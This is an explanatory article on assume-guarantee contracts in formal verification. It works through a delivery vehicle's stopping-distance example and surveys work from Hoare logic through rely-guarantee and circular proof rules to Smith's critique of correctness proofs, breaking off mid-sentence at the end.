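# Assume-guarantee contracts: stating what a safety proof assumes about its environment

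## What an assume-guarantee contract says

An assume-guarantee contract specifies a piece of a system in two parts. The assumption describes the conditions in which the piece will be used, and the guarantee describes what it does under those conditions. Engineers write such contracts when several firms build the parts of one car or aircraft, and computer scientists use them to split a proof about a large system into proofs about its pieces. The idea grew out of program logic, where a programmer pairs a precondition on a program's inputs with a postcondition on its results. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) extended it to systems that run continuously and interact with the physical world. The core definition has hardly changed since, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary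 Partitions* (2026) still uses it.

People write contracts because every safety proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions. A proof that a vehicle will not hit an obstacle relies on facts about its brakes, its sensors and the road. Designers often leave such facts unstated. In *Contracts for System Design*, a monograph on the whole field, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) point out that nobody can compare an unstated assumption with the actual properties of the other parts.

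### A delivery vehicle and its stopping distance

A small delivery vehicle travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h). When its sensor detects an obstacle, the control software takes 0.5 s to react, and the vehicle then brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 0.5 × 10 = 5 m before the brakes engage. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration b takes a further v²/(2b), here 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. The total stopping distance is therefore 15 m.

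The component, which is the part the proof is about, is the control software, including the speed it holds and its reaction time. The environment is everything the component interacts with: the sensor, the brakes, the tyres, the road, the obstacles and any people nearby. The contract is as follows.

- Assumption: the obstacle is stationary, the sensor detects it at 15 m or more, and braking reaches 5 m/s².
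- Guarantee: the vehicle does not collide with the obstacle.

(At exactly 15 m the vehicle comes to rest with nothing to spare. A real designer would add a margin, which changes the numbers and nothing else.)

On a wet road the same brakes might reach only 2.5 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 20 m and the total rises to 25 m. If the sensor detects an obstacle at 15 m, the vehicle has 10 m left when it starts to brake, and it hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 10), or about 7 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this road because one of its premises is false there.

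The premise "braking reaches 5 m/s²" rules out wet roads, worn tyres, steep descents and a heavy load, since each of them lowers the deceleration. "The road is dry" would have been easier to check, but it would not have ruled out worn tyres, steep descents or a heavy load.

The stopping-distance formula is a very small world model. A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs, in this case brake commands, affect the world, and a safety proof holds relative to that description. Guaranteed safe AI, a research framework from 2024, would base proofs about advanced AI systems on world models that cover far more than one vehicle and one road.

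### Traces, implementations and valid environments

The theory makes this precise using traces. A trace is a record of the values of the relevant variables over time in one run. For the vehicle, these variables are its position and speed, the distance to the obstacle, the brake command and the deceleration the vehicle actually reaches.

A component M is, mathematically, the set of traces that its behaviour permits. An environment E is also a set of traces. When a component runs in an environment, only the traces that both permit can occur, so the combined system is the intersection M ∩ E. The assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of traces too, and the contract is the pair (A, G). Two definitions do most of the work:

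- E is a valid environment for the contract if all its traces lie in A, that is, E ⊆ A.
- M implements the contract if each of its traces lies in G or outside A, that is, M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all traces not in A.

The condition on M is the same as M ∩ A ⊆ G, which means that whenever the assumption holds, so does the guarantee. In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) say that M implements the contract if M, combined with any valid environment, satisfies G. This is closer to how an engineer would think of it. The two versions are equivalent because A is itself the largest valid environment, and a component that meets the guarantee in A also meets it in every smaller environment.

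If M implements the contract and E is valid, every trace of M ∩ E lies in G. *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems* (Westman and Nyberg, 2017) describes a client that outsources a component to a supplier. The supplier is responsible for the condition on M and the client for the condition on E, and neither has to see the other's design.

Sets of traces are usually infinite, and *Pacti* (2023) notes that the standard definitions are not well suited to software implementation. In practice, people write A and G as formulas, such as "detection distance ≥ 15 and deceleration ≥ 5", and have a program work with the formulas. Four possible runs of the vehicle show which traces the contract allows.

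| Detection distance | Deceleration reached | Assumption | Outcome | Allowed by the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 5 m/s² | true | stops after 15 m | yes |
| 15 m | 5 m/s² | true | collides | no |
| 30 m | 2.5 m/s² | false | stops after 25 m | yes |
| 15 m | 2.5 m/s² | false | collides at about 7 m/s | yes |

In the last row, assumption A does not hold, so the contract permits any behaviour. Control software that accelerates towards obstacles whenever the road is wet would implement this contract just as correctly as software that brakes as hard as it can. A designer who wants the vehicle to slow down in the rain needs a separate contract with a weaker assumption.

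The largest implementation of (A, G) is the set G ∪ ¬A. Many papers therefore start by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A and call the resulting contract saturated, or in canonical form. This replacement doesn't change which components implement the contract. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) checked this in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* using Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, for a version of the theory that uses momentary states instead of traces.

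The definition applies to whole traces and ignores the order of events. Suppose the vehicle hits an obstacle on a dry road in minute two, and rain reduces its braking to 2.5 m/s² in minute ten. The trace as a whole lies outside A, so the contract allows it, including the collision. This result is unwanted, and a stricter definition from work on concurrent programs rules it out. Under that definition, a component may not break its guarantee before the environment has broken the assumption.

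### Contracts that hold for the wrong reason

In the 2018 monograph, Benveniste and colleagues name two minimum requirements for a contract to be useful. It must be consistent, meaning that some component can implement it, and compatible, meaning that it has some valid environment.

With bare sets, both requirements are too easy to meet. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a component with no traces implements every contract. The 2007 paper by Benveniste and colleagues fixes this by specifying which variables the component controls. A vehicle's software, for example, controls the brake command but not the positions of obstacles. A real component must accept any values of the variables it does not control, a condition called receptiveness. The paper calls a contract consistent if, for every possible history of the variables the component does not control, G contains a trace with that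 history. It calls a contract compatible if, for every possible history of the variables the component does control, A contains a trace with that history.

The vehicle example can show both failures. If the guarantee is "the vehicle holds 10 m/s throughout and never collides", with no assumption about obstacles, then no trace satisfies it once an obstacle stands in the lane, so the contract is inconsistent. A contract that assumes "the vehicle never issues a brake command" is incompatible, because the component controls that command and no environment can ensure the assumption holds.

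Vacuous satisfaction is harder to notice. A component satisfies a contract vacuously if it does so only because the assumption is false. If the vehicle's assumption includes "braking reaches 20 m/s²", which no delivery van on ordinary tyres attains, then every control program implements the contract on every real road. A proof that a program implements this contract is valid, but it doesn't show that the program is safe.

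Westman and Nyberg analyse a related defect, in which the models of the component and the environment contradict each other. Suppose one engineer models the vehicle with the equation "deceleration = 5" and another models the wet road with "deceleration = 2.5". No trace satisfies both equations, so M ∩ E is empty and contains no collisions. The guarantee is then what they call "trivially fulfilled". Receptiveness would normally prevent this, because the vehicle's model would not be allowed to fix a variable that the road controls. But receptiveness requires every variable to be classified as an input or an output, and engineers often model physical parts, such as resistors, with equations that don't make this distinction.

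For those cases, Westman and Nyberg add one condition on the component and one on the environment. The component must still satisfy A ∩ M ⊆ G, and now also A ∩ G ⊆ M. The environment must satisfy E ⊆ A and now also share at least one trace with G. Because E ⊆ A, that shared trace lies in A ∩ G and therefore in M, so the combined system has at least one trace. All of the combined system's traces satisfy the guarantee because E ∩ M ⊆ A ∩ M ⊆ G.

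The two conditions on the component seem very restrictive, though. Together they force A ∩ M = A ∩ G, so where the assumption holds, the component must be capable of everything the contract allows. Read literally, this excludes vehicle software that always stops 3 m short of the obstacle, because the contract also allows stopping 1 m short. The conditions suit parts whose guarantee is an equation that determines their behaviour, like the gauge in the paper's example, but are rather poorly suited to a guarantee like "no collision", which allows many different behaviours.

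### Safety and liveness

Guarantees and assumptions come in two basic kinds, safety properties and liveness properties, which differ in whether a violation can be observed in a finite run. Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps. "No collision" is a safety property because in any trace that violates it, the collision happens by some moment and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, as in "the vehicle eventually delivers the parcel". No finite run can refute this, because the parcel may still come however long the customer has waited.

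More formally, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has a continuation in P. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. For example, "the vehicle delivers the parcel within 40 minutes" is a safety property, because once 40 minutes have passed without a delivery, nothing that happens later can satisfy it.

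A system can trivially satisfy a guarantee made only of safety properties. A vehicle that never leaves the depot hits no stationary obstacle, so it implements the contract above on any road in any weather. Designers therefore usually want a liveness property or a deadline as well as the safety guarantee. These require more assumptions, because delivery depends on open roads, a charged battery and a customer who answers the door.

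The same distinction applies to assumptions. If an assumption is a safety property, its failure can in principle be detected from a finite record. No finite record can show that "the pedestrian will eventually leave the crossing" is false, so to test that assumption, an engineer first has to add a time limit.

### What one can do with an assumption

Once an assumption is written down, someone has to make it credible. They can prove it, check it while the system runs, or accept it on evidence and make a named person or organisation responsible for it.

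Discharging an assumption means proving that another component or a physical limit makes it true. Suppose the sensor's maker supplies a contract guaranteeing that, in clear air, the sensor detects any stationary obstacle taller than 30 cm at 20 m or more. Since 20 m exceeds 15 m, that guarantee covers the control software's detection assumption. Benveniste and colleagues observed in 2007 that when designers combine two contracts, each component becomes part of the other's environment, and its guarantee can relax what the other must assume. But the sensor's guarantee holds only in clear air and for obstacles taller than 30 cm, conditions the software's contract did not mention. The proof now rests on these two assumptions instead of the original one. They may well be easier to satisfy, but someone still has to account for fog and for lower obstacles, such as a 20 cm kerbstone.

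A monitor checks an assumption during operation. It is a program that watches a run and reports when a stated property has failed. Benveniste and colleagues write in the monograph that tools can generate monitors automatically from formal contracts and build them into the running system to diagnose failures. A monitor can refute an assumption but cannot confirm it. *Contract Theories*, a set of lecture slides by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), states that a test of an environment proves the environment invalid if it returns "false" and proves nothing otherwise.

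Timing is also a serious problem for the vehicle. The software can measure the deceleration the road allows only when it brakes, and on the wet road it then has 10 m left to stop but needs 20 m. The monitor would report the failure correctly, but the vehicle would still crash. A short brake test at the start of each trip gives an earlier warning, but it adds the assumption that the road ahead resembles the road where the brakes were tested.

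Some assumptions concern quantities that the component cannot observe. Westman and Nyberg give the example of a fuel gauge that computes the level in a tank from a voltage, assuming that the voltage is 5 V times the fraction of the tank that is full. If the battery drops to 4 V, a full tank reads 80%. The gauge has no connection to the tank or to the battery's reference voltage, so no program inside the gauge could detect the error without an added sensor.

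The remaining option is to accept the assumption on evidence. For the braking assumption, the evidence might be a series of brake tests on dry and wet asphalt with new and worn tyres. The assumption's owner, perhaps the company that runs the fleet, would repeat the tests when the tyres change and take the vehicles off the road when the figures no longer hold. According to Incer and colleagues, Werner Damm, one of the engineers behind the contract approach, proposed attaching a confidence level to each assumption so that a reader can tell a measured fact from a hope. The 2018 monograph makes the related point that written assumptions help assign responsibility to a definite party.

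Assumptions about faults usually belong here. The running example in the 2007 paper is a control unit with a second unit that monitors it. If the control unit fails, the monitoring unit prevents a specified dangerous output, assuming it has not failed too. No proof about the logic of either unit can establish that assumption, which depends on failure rates and on whether a single cause, such as a shared power supply, could disable both units.

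None of this helps with an assumption that nobody wrote down. Benveniste and colleagues report that incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use are a recurrent cause of failures between manufacturers and suppliers. The usual omissions they list include failure modes, boundary conditions and interference through shared resources. The delivery vehicle example omits the last of these. The calculation treats the vehicle's reaction time of 0.5 s as a property of the software, but it also depends on the processor that runs the software. If route planning on the same processor delays the reaction to 1 s, the vehicle needs 20 m to stop on a perfectly dry road.

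## Proving components that affect one another, from 1969

A route planner can delay the brakes when the two programs share a processor. Computer scientists had met the same problem decades earlier in proofs about programs that share memory. Between 1969 and 1999, they worked out rules for using one component's guarantee to show that another's assumption holds, and they learned when such rules lead to false conclusions.

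### Preconditions and postconditions

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare proposed proving programs correct from axioms and rules of inference, as mathematicians prove theorems. His basic statement, now called a Hoare triple, is usually written {P} C {Q}. It means that if the precondition P holds when program C starts, the postcondition Q holds when C finishes. For example, {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1} is true, where x := x + 1 adds 1 to x. A triple does not guarantee that C finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every triple.

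Triples combine when one program runs after another. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} are both true, then so is {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}. The postcondition of C₁ is the precondition of C₂, so only P remains to be established elsewhere. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport later treated this rule as the simplest instance of a general principle for combining components, in *Composing Specifications* (1993).

Hoare also described three things that may happen when a program adds 1 to the largest integer its computer can represent: the program stops without a result, the result stays at the maximum, or it wraps round to 0. If a proof depends on one of these, he wanted the programmer to list it among the preconditions. Anyone who moves the program to a different machine can then find the places that need to change.

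He listed parallel execution among the features he had not covered, and expected no great difficulty with it if the programming language stayed simple. But a triple proved for a program running alone may no longer hold when another program runs in parallel and changes variables they share.

Suppose two loading bays at a depot share a counter x, which starts at 0. Bay 1 loads one parcel and its program runs x := x + 1. Bay 2 loads two, and its program runs x := x + 2. Run alone, bay 1's program satisfies {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1}. If bay 2's program runs at the same time, x may be 3 when bay 1's program finishes. The precondition covers only the moment bay 1's program starts, and bay 2 changes x after that.

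The total can also be wrong. A processor normally carries out x := x + 1 by reading x, adding 1 and writing the result back. Suppose bay 1's program reads 0, then bay 2's program reads 0 and writes 2, and then bay 1's program writes 1. The counter ends at 1, although three parcels have been loaded.

### The interference check

Susan Owicki tackled this problem in her 1975 doctoral thesis at Cornell University, supervised by David Gries. In the Owicki–Gries method, the programmer first proves each program by itself and writes down the assertions the proof uses before and after every statement. The programmer then checks that no statement of one program can falsify any assertion in the other program's proof. If the proofs pass this test, which Owicki called interference freedom, both postconditions hold after the programs have run in parallel.

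For the counter, assume for now that each addition is a single indivisible step. The assertion "x = 0" before bay 1's statement fails the test, because bay 2 may already have added 2. Weaker assertions pass:

- Bay 1: {x = 0 or x = 2} x := x + 1 {x = 1 or x = 3}
- Bay 2: {x = 0 or x = 1} x := x + 2 {x = 2 or x = 3}

A statement runs only when its own precondition holds, which leaves one possible value of x in each of the four cases to check.

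| Statement that runs | Assertion it must not falsify | x before | x after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := x + 1 | x = 0 or x = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x := x + 1 | x = 2 or x = 3 | 2 | 3 |
| x := x + 2 | x = 0 or x = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x := x + 2 | x = 1 or x = 3 | 1 | 3 |

All four assertions survive. Once both programs have finished, both postconditions hold, and the only value that satisfies both is x = 3.

The number of checks grows quickly with the length of the programs. A sequence of 20 statements has 21 assertions, so two such programs need 2 × 20 × 21 = 840 checks, and changing either program can mean repeating many of them. The computer scientist Cliff Jones lists further objections in his lecture slides *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)* (2016). The checks can be made only once both programs and their proofs exist. The method also relies on some fixed unit, such as a whole assignment,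 being indivisible, which real processors do not guarantee.

Small changes to a program can also require new ideas in its proof. If both bays add 2, the counter should end at 4, but assertions about x alone can't prove it, because x = 2 doesn't show which bay has finished. The proof then needs extra variables, which the real programs never use, to record what each program has done.

### Rely and guarantee conditions

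Jones solved this by stating the permitted interference in each program's specification before anyone writes the program. He published the method in a 1981 monograph, *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*, and in a 1983 article, *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*. The specification of a program c has four parts, written {p, r} c {g, q}. The precondition p and the postcondition q work as before. The rely condition r describes every change that other programs may make to the shared data while c runs, and the guarantee condition g describes every change that c may make. Both r and g relate the values before a single step to the values after it. For instance, "the counter never decreases" becomes x′ ≥ x, where x is the counter's value before the step and x′ is its value after.

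In present-day notation, the rule for running c₁ and c₂ in parallel is as follows.

- Prove {p₁, r ∨ g₂} c₁ {g₁, q₁}.
- Prove {p₂, r ∨ g₁} c₂ {g₂, q₂}.
- Conclude {p₁ ∧ p₂, r} c₁ ∥ c₂ {g₁ ∨ g₂, q₁ ∧ q₂}.

Any step not taken by c₁ is either a step of c₂, which satisfies g₂, or a step from outside the pair, which satisfies r. So c₁ must tolerate any step that satisfies r ∨ g₂ ("r or g₂"). Each component's proof may use only assertions that remain true after any step the others are permitted to take.

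To apply the rule to the counter, let a₁ be the amount bay 1 has added so far and a₂ the amount bay 2 has added. These are bookkeeping variables, and in the proof each program updates its own in the same indivisible step in which it updates x.

- g₁: bay 1 leaves a₂ alone and changes x and a₁ by the same amount.
- g₂: bay 2 leaves a₁ alone and changes x and a₂ by the same amount.
- r: nobody else changes x, a₁ or a₂.
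- p₁ is "a₁ = 0 and x = a₁ + a₂", and q₁ is "a₁ = 1 and x = a₁ + a₂".
- p₂ is "a₂ = 0 and x = a₁ + a₂", and q₂ is "a₂ = 2 and x = a₁ + a₂".

A step by bay 2 cannot falsify p₁, because it leaves a₁ unchanged and raises x and a₂ by the same amount. Bay 1's own step turns p₁ into q₁ and satisfies g₁, and bay 2 cannot falsify q₁ for the same reason. The argument for bay 2 is the same with the roles swapped. At the end q₁ and q₂ both hold, so x = 1 + 2 = 3. If both bays add 2, changing one number in the proof gives x = 4.

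Bay 1's proof relies on g₂ rather than on bay 2's program, so the depot could replace that program with one that adds 1 twice without rechecking bay 1. If bay 1 instead reads x into a private variable t and writes t + 1 in a later step, the program can lose parcels, and the method correctly fails to prove it. The proof would need t = x at the moment of writing, and a step by bay 2 can make that false.

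### Assumptions about whole runs

Rely conditions describe single steps on shared memory. Also in 1981, Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published a rule for processes that communicate only by messages. According to Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Misra and Chandy covered only safety properties and stated assumptions and guarantees about history variables, which record the communication so far.

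Amir Pnueli brought in temporal logic, whose formulas can express that something always holds or eventually happens during a run. His modular rule of 1985 is the simplest rule for components that run side by side. If M₁ ensures A, and M₂ ensures G whenever A holds, then M₁ and M₂ together ensure G.

The rule has a one-line proof when components are represented as sets of traces. The premises are M₁ ⊆ A and M₂ ∩ A ⊆ G. Every trace in M₁ ∩ M₂ is in M₁, and therefore in A. It is also in M₂, so it is in M₂ ∩ A, and therefore in G. The argument does not depend on the order of events, so the rule works for liveness properties as well as safety properties. The rule applies to the sensor, whose 20 m guarantee discharges the control software's 15 m assumption.

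Splitting the proof saves work when A is much simpler than M₁. A model checker is a program that examines every reachable state of a finite model, and the number of states multiplies when components run together. Two components with 10,000 states each can have 100 million states in combination. If A needs only 10 states, two separate checks of at most 100,000 states each can replace the combined check. In the method of *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994), the user can supply A as a formula or as a small finite-state model. Users had to find a good A by hand until researchers began to automate the search in the early 2000s.

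The rule requires M₁ to ensure A without help from M₂. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, compare the rule to Hoare's rule for running one program after another, because the proof treats the components as a pipeline even when they exchange messages in both directions.

Some systems do not fit a pipeline because their components depend on one another. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its computers synchronise their clocks using a list of which computers are currently working, and they keep that list up to date using the synchronised clocks. Rushby writes that this mutual dependence "cannot simply be legislated away".

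### When circular reasoning is sound

Jones's rule already has this circular form, since the proof for bay 1 uses g₂ and the proof for bay 2 uses g₁. In general, component 1 guarantees P₁ assuming P₂, component 2 guarantees P₂ assuming P₁, and the aim is to conclude that P₁ and P₂ both hold without any assumption. This doesn't follow by logic alone, because "P₁ if P₂" and "P₂ if P₁" are both true when P₁ and P₂ are both false.

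Time can make it valid. Suppose two delivery vehicles meet in a narrow depot aisle. P₁ is "vehicle 1 stays in the north half" and P₂ is "vehicle 2 stays in the south half". Neither maker will give an unconditional guarantee, because a vehicle may have to swerve if the other one crosses the middle. Time advances in control steps, and the two contracts are, for every n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

- If P₂ holds for the first n steps, then P₁ holds for the first n + 1 steps.
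- If P₁ holds for the first n steps, then P₂ holds for the first n + 1 steps.

Each guarantee holds for one step longer than its assumption. The proof is by induction on the number of steps, n. For n = 0 both properties hold, because nothing has happened yet. If both hold for the first n steps, then vehicle 1's contract gives P₁ for the first n + 1 steps, and vehicle 2's contract gives P₂ for the same steps. Both properties therefore hold for the first n steps, however large n is. Since they are safety properties, any violation would appear after finitely many steps, so both hold for the whole run.

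Less formally, if either vehicle ever crossed the middle, there would be a first step when this happened. Whichever vehicle crossed at that step would have broken its contract, because the other had stayed in its own half at every earlier step.

The argument relies on each guarantee lasting one step longer than its assumption and on both properties being safety properties. It can fail if either condition does not hold.

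#### Without a delay

Suppose component 1 runs x := y, component 2 runs y := x, and each output equals its input at the same instant. Both components satisfy the contract "output 0 if the input is 0", but x = y = 1 also solves the two equations. In that run both inputs are 1, so both assumptions are false and both contracts hold vacuously.

Here the guarantee holds for exactly as long as the assumption does. The induction cannot start, because proving x = 0 at the first instant requires y = 0 at that instant, and proving y = 0 then requires x = 0 at the same instant.

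*Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) excludes such loops from the models an engineer can write. In its formalism, time advances in rounds, and each variable has an old value at the start of a round and a new value at the end. If one variable's new value depends on another's, the other must be computed first, so these dependencies must not form a cycle. The pair above violates this condition. If one component reads the old value instead, the pair becomes legal, and two variables that start at 0 stay at 0.

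#### With "eventually" in place of "never"

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the other failure in their 1993 paper with two components connected in a loop. Component 1 sends a "1" only after it has received a "2", and component 2 sends a "2" only after it has received a "1". Two contracts describe them correctly:

- Component 1 never sends a "1", assuming it never receives a "2".
- Component 2 never sends a "2", assuming it never receives a "1".

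Circular reasoning leads to the correct conclusion that neither component ever sends anything. Replacing "never" with "eventually" gives contracts in which component 1 eventually sends a "1" if it eventually receives a "2", and likewise for component 2. The same two components also satisfy these contracts, but circular reasoning now leads to the false conclusion that both will send, because each component waits forever for the other.

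The induction works here, but it doesn't prove that the property holds for the whole run. No finite run violates "component 1 eventually sends", so the induction can pass through every finite number of steps even in a run where nothing ever happens. Checking every finite beginning of a run is enough only for safety properties. Abadi and Lamport call violations of "eventually" properties "sins of omission" because they occur at no particular moment.

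Adding a deadline fixes the example. Each component must now send within five steps, assuming the other does. After four steps without a message, neither has missed the deadline, so the one-step rule requires component 1 to send in the fifth step, whatever component 2 does in that step. A component that only waits does not implement this contract, so its proof fails and the designer learns about the deadlock.

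### What Abadi and Lamport require

The 1993 paper generalizes these examples into a theorem that a system with several components guarantees M under an outer environment assumption E if three conditions hold.

- The guarantees of the components together imply M.
- The assumption of each component follows from E and the guarantees of the components.
- Each component implements its own contract.

Abadi and Lamport point out that this reasoning is circular, so it is not always valid. Their main additional requirement is that the environment assumptions be safety properties, but the guarantees may include liveness properties.

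They also require a record of which component causes each change. Their example is a clock circuit that advances a counter each time it receives an acknowledgement of the previous value. An "anti-clock" sends the acknowledgements and relies on its environment to advance the counter. Both circuits produce the same sequence of values, so if the counter stops, a trace that lists only values cannot show which one failed.

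In the 1993 theorem, a contract is "E implies M" over the whole run. Under this definition, the vehicle's collision in minute two does not break the contract, because rain in minute ten makes E false. Abadi and Lamport later found a better form, which they used in the 1995 paper. It requires M to remain true at least one step longer than E. In the vehicle example, E still holds in minute two, so the collision breaks the contract.

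The stricter form does not rule out any program that the looser form allows. A program could take advantage of the looser form only by predicting that the environment would later break its assumption, and no program controls its environment well enough to do that. The stricter form was chosen because it gives simpler rules for combining contracts.

The rules use the safety part of a property F, which is the strongest safety property that F implies. To show that components with contracts (E₁, M₁), …, (Eₙ, Mₙ) together implement a contract (E, M), an engineer proves three conditions. Every Eᵢ must follow from the safety parts of E and of the component guarantees. The full M must follow from E and the full guarantees. If E fails, the safety part of M must hold for at least one more step. In practice, the first condition again restricts the assumptions Eᵢ to safety properties.

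Abadi and Lamport apply this theorem to two queues connected in series, each with room for N items. Together these should behave like one queue with room for 2N + 1 items, since the channel between them holds one more. In the style of model they find easiest to use, only one component's outputs change at a time. The claim is false in that style, because the separate contracts don't prevent two components from changing their outputs in the same step. To complete the proof, they had to add the explicit assumption that outputs of different components never change simultaneously. Most engineers would regard this as a convention of the notation and not think to write it down.

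Their 1995 paper contains a second theorem, for splitting an existing system into parts. The example is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process replaces a with a − b whenever a > b, and another replaces b with b − a whenever b > a. Suppose a programmer splits the first process's work into two steps: copying b into a private variable, then subtracting the copy from a. A similar split lost parcels at the depot, but this one is harmless because the other process changes b only when b > a, and a remains the larger number until the subtraction.

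The refined process therefore needs only the assumption that b does not change while a > b, which is far shorter than a full description of the other process. The theorem lets the programmer check this assumption against the original, simple version of the other process, even if its final version is also split into smaller steps.

Abadi and Lamport acknowledge that by 1995 they had applied the theorem for combining contracts only to toy examples. The theorem for splitting systems had one substantial application, verifying a multiplier circuit. They add that an engineer who uses a component in only one system does not need a general contract. Lamport later titled a paper on the subject *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

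### McMillan's rule

Ken McMillan, at Cadence Berkeley Labs, wanted to use circular arguments for liveness properties too. His *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) builds induction over time into the proof rule. Every statement in the circular argument must have the form "at every time t, p holds". When proving statement q at time t, the engineer may use statement p only up to time t − 1. The engineer must prove that q never fails at a time when p has held at every earlier time. A model checker can test this for a finite component.

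With more than two statements, the proof of one statement at time t may use some of the others at the same time t. McMillan draws an arrow from each statement to every statement whose proof uses it, and requires every loop of arrows to contain at least one arrow with a delay of one time unit.

Because p may itself contain "eventually", the rule covers some circular liveness arguments. McMillan's example is Tomasulo's algorithm, a way for a processor to execute instructions out of order. Each instruction waits in a slot called a reservation station until its inputs arrive, and those inputs may be results of other instructions. So there are two statements to prove:

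- At every time, if a station holds an instruction, its inputs eventually arrive.
- At every time, if a station holds an instruction, its result eventually appears.

The proof that inputs arrive and the proof that results appear each assume what the other proves. But an instruction that produces a value always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. To prove that inputs arrive for an instruction entering at time t, we need only assume that results appear for instructions that entered by t − 1. The induction is over the times at which instructions enter, so it doesn't matter how long any result takes to appear.

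The two components that wait for each other have no such ordering. McMillan's rule allows no assumption about component 2 in the proof at time 0 that component 1 eventually sends, so the proof correctly fails.

The method reduced the processor proof to five model-checking problems, each with at most 20 state variables. Checking all five took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II, and the proof covered any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units. The proof also needed fairness conditions on the arbiters, the circuits that decide which instruction may use a shared unit next, because an instruction that an arbiter passed over forever would never produce its result.

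McMillan only sketched why his rule is sound. Rushby stated the two-component version in PVS, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and found a short proof by induction over time. He reports that his group's first attempt had been long and difficult, and that other groups had apparently spent months on similar attempts and failed.

A sound rule can still fail to prove some true statements. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, showed that several circular rules have this defect, mostly for liveness properties, and gave a circular rule without it. They also showed how to convert proofs efficiently between their circular rules and non-circular ones. These circular rules are therefore a convenience, since anything proved with them can also be proved non-circularly with a suitable intermediate assumption.

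### Assumptions that no component discharges

Each of these rules leaves an assumption in its conclusion. In Jones's rule, it is the rely condition r. At the depot, r requires that nothing apart from the two bays changes the counter, so a maintenance program that resets it at midnight would violate r. In Abadi and Lamport's theorems, it is the outer assumption E. In Rushby's version of McMillan's rule, it is a property H that both components may use, and H remains in the conclusion only if the proof uses it.

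An engineer can shrink E by treating more of the environment as components and proving guarantees for them. This works for anything built to a specification. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, describe an open system as one whose environment neither the system nor its implementor controls. In the keyboard example from their 1993 paper, the designer may assume that the user never presses two keys at once, but cannot require it, because the software does not control the user's fingers. If the user does so, the system's obligations "are void", as Abadi and Gordon Plotkin put it in *A Logical View of Composition* (1993).

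In their 1995 paper, Abadi and Lamport also allow a proof to use a law of nature as an extra assumption, for example that time only moves forward. For a model of a complete system, they suggest making such a fact part of the model, for instance by adding a component that advances time.

One could do the same with the delivery vehicle by adding a component called "road" that guarantees a deceleration of 5 m/s². This would formally discharge the braking assumption, but nobody built the road to that specification, so someone still has to check whether the real road matches the model.

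## Assumptions about the physical world, and verified systems that failed, from 1985

Someone has to check the delivery vehicle's braking assumption by measurement. No program determines how well tyres grip a wet road, so no proof about software can discharge that assumption.

### What a proof relates to what

Brian Cantwell Smith made the classic argument for this in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States, because its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The people assessing the threat doubted the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and nobody launched a counter-attack. Smith argued that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the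 false alarm.

A designer starts from a model of the world, which leaves out almost everything. The model behind the Thule system did not include lunar reflections. The designer then writes a specification and a program, both based on that model. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program satisfies the specification. Because the specification and the program share a model, the proof cannot reveal what the model omits. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

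Even within the model, the specification may not capture what its author wanted. Smith's example is a program that must split a number C into factors A and B with A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably meets this specification. If the author rules out the factor 1, the program can answer −1 and −14 when given 14. Smith thought attempts at proof were useful because they force people to spell out the model and often turn up mistakes.

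Nothing comparable happens between the model and the world. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal and miss bicycles, which contain too little. Simulation doesn't help, because a simulator runs on the same kind of model. If the delivery vehicle's simulator always applies a deceleration of 5 m/s², software that passes every simulated test can still let the vehicle hit obstacles in the rain.

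Smith also tried to write a contract for a refrigerator. The customer asks for an internal temperature of 3 to 6 °C, at most 200 watts and a manufacturing cost below $100. But the customer also expects that the refrigerator won't fling out projectiles when the door opens, that nobody will run a toaster inside it, and that it will stay plugged in. Smith concluded that every specification relies on a background of assumptions that nobody can list in full. (Work on safety world models since 2024 calls the claim that nothing relevant is missing the completeness assumption.)

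Smith's argument defeats the claim that a proof guarantees what a machine will do in the world, but it shows less about any single assumption. Smith wrote that there was no theory of how models relate to the world, but an engineer needs no such theory to measure a van's deceleration on wet asphalt. The engineer can't, however, measure a factor that nobody has thought of. Smith's remedy was experience in real use, with room for failure, and he pointed out that a missile defence system would never get such a trial.

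### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, turned the gap between model and world into a method. He set it out in *The World and the Machine* (1995) and, with Pamela Zave, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). An engineer who uses it writes down three things:

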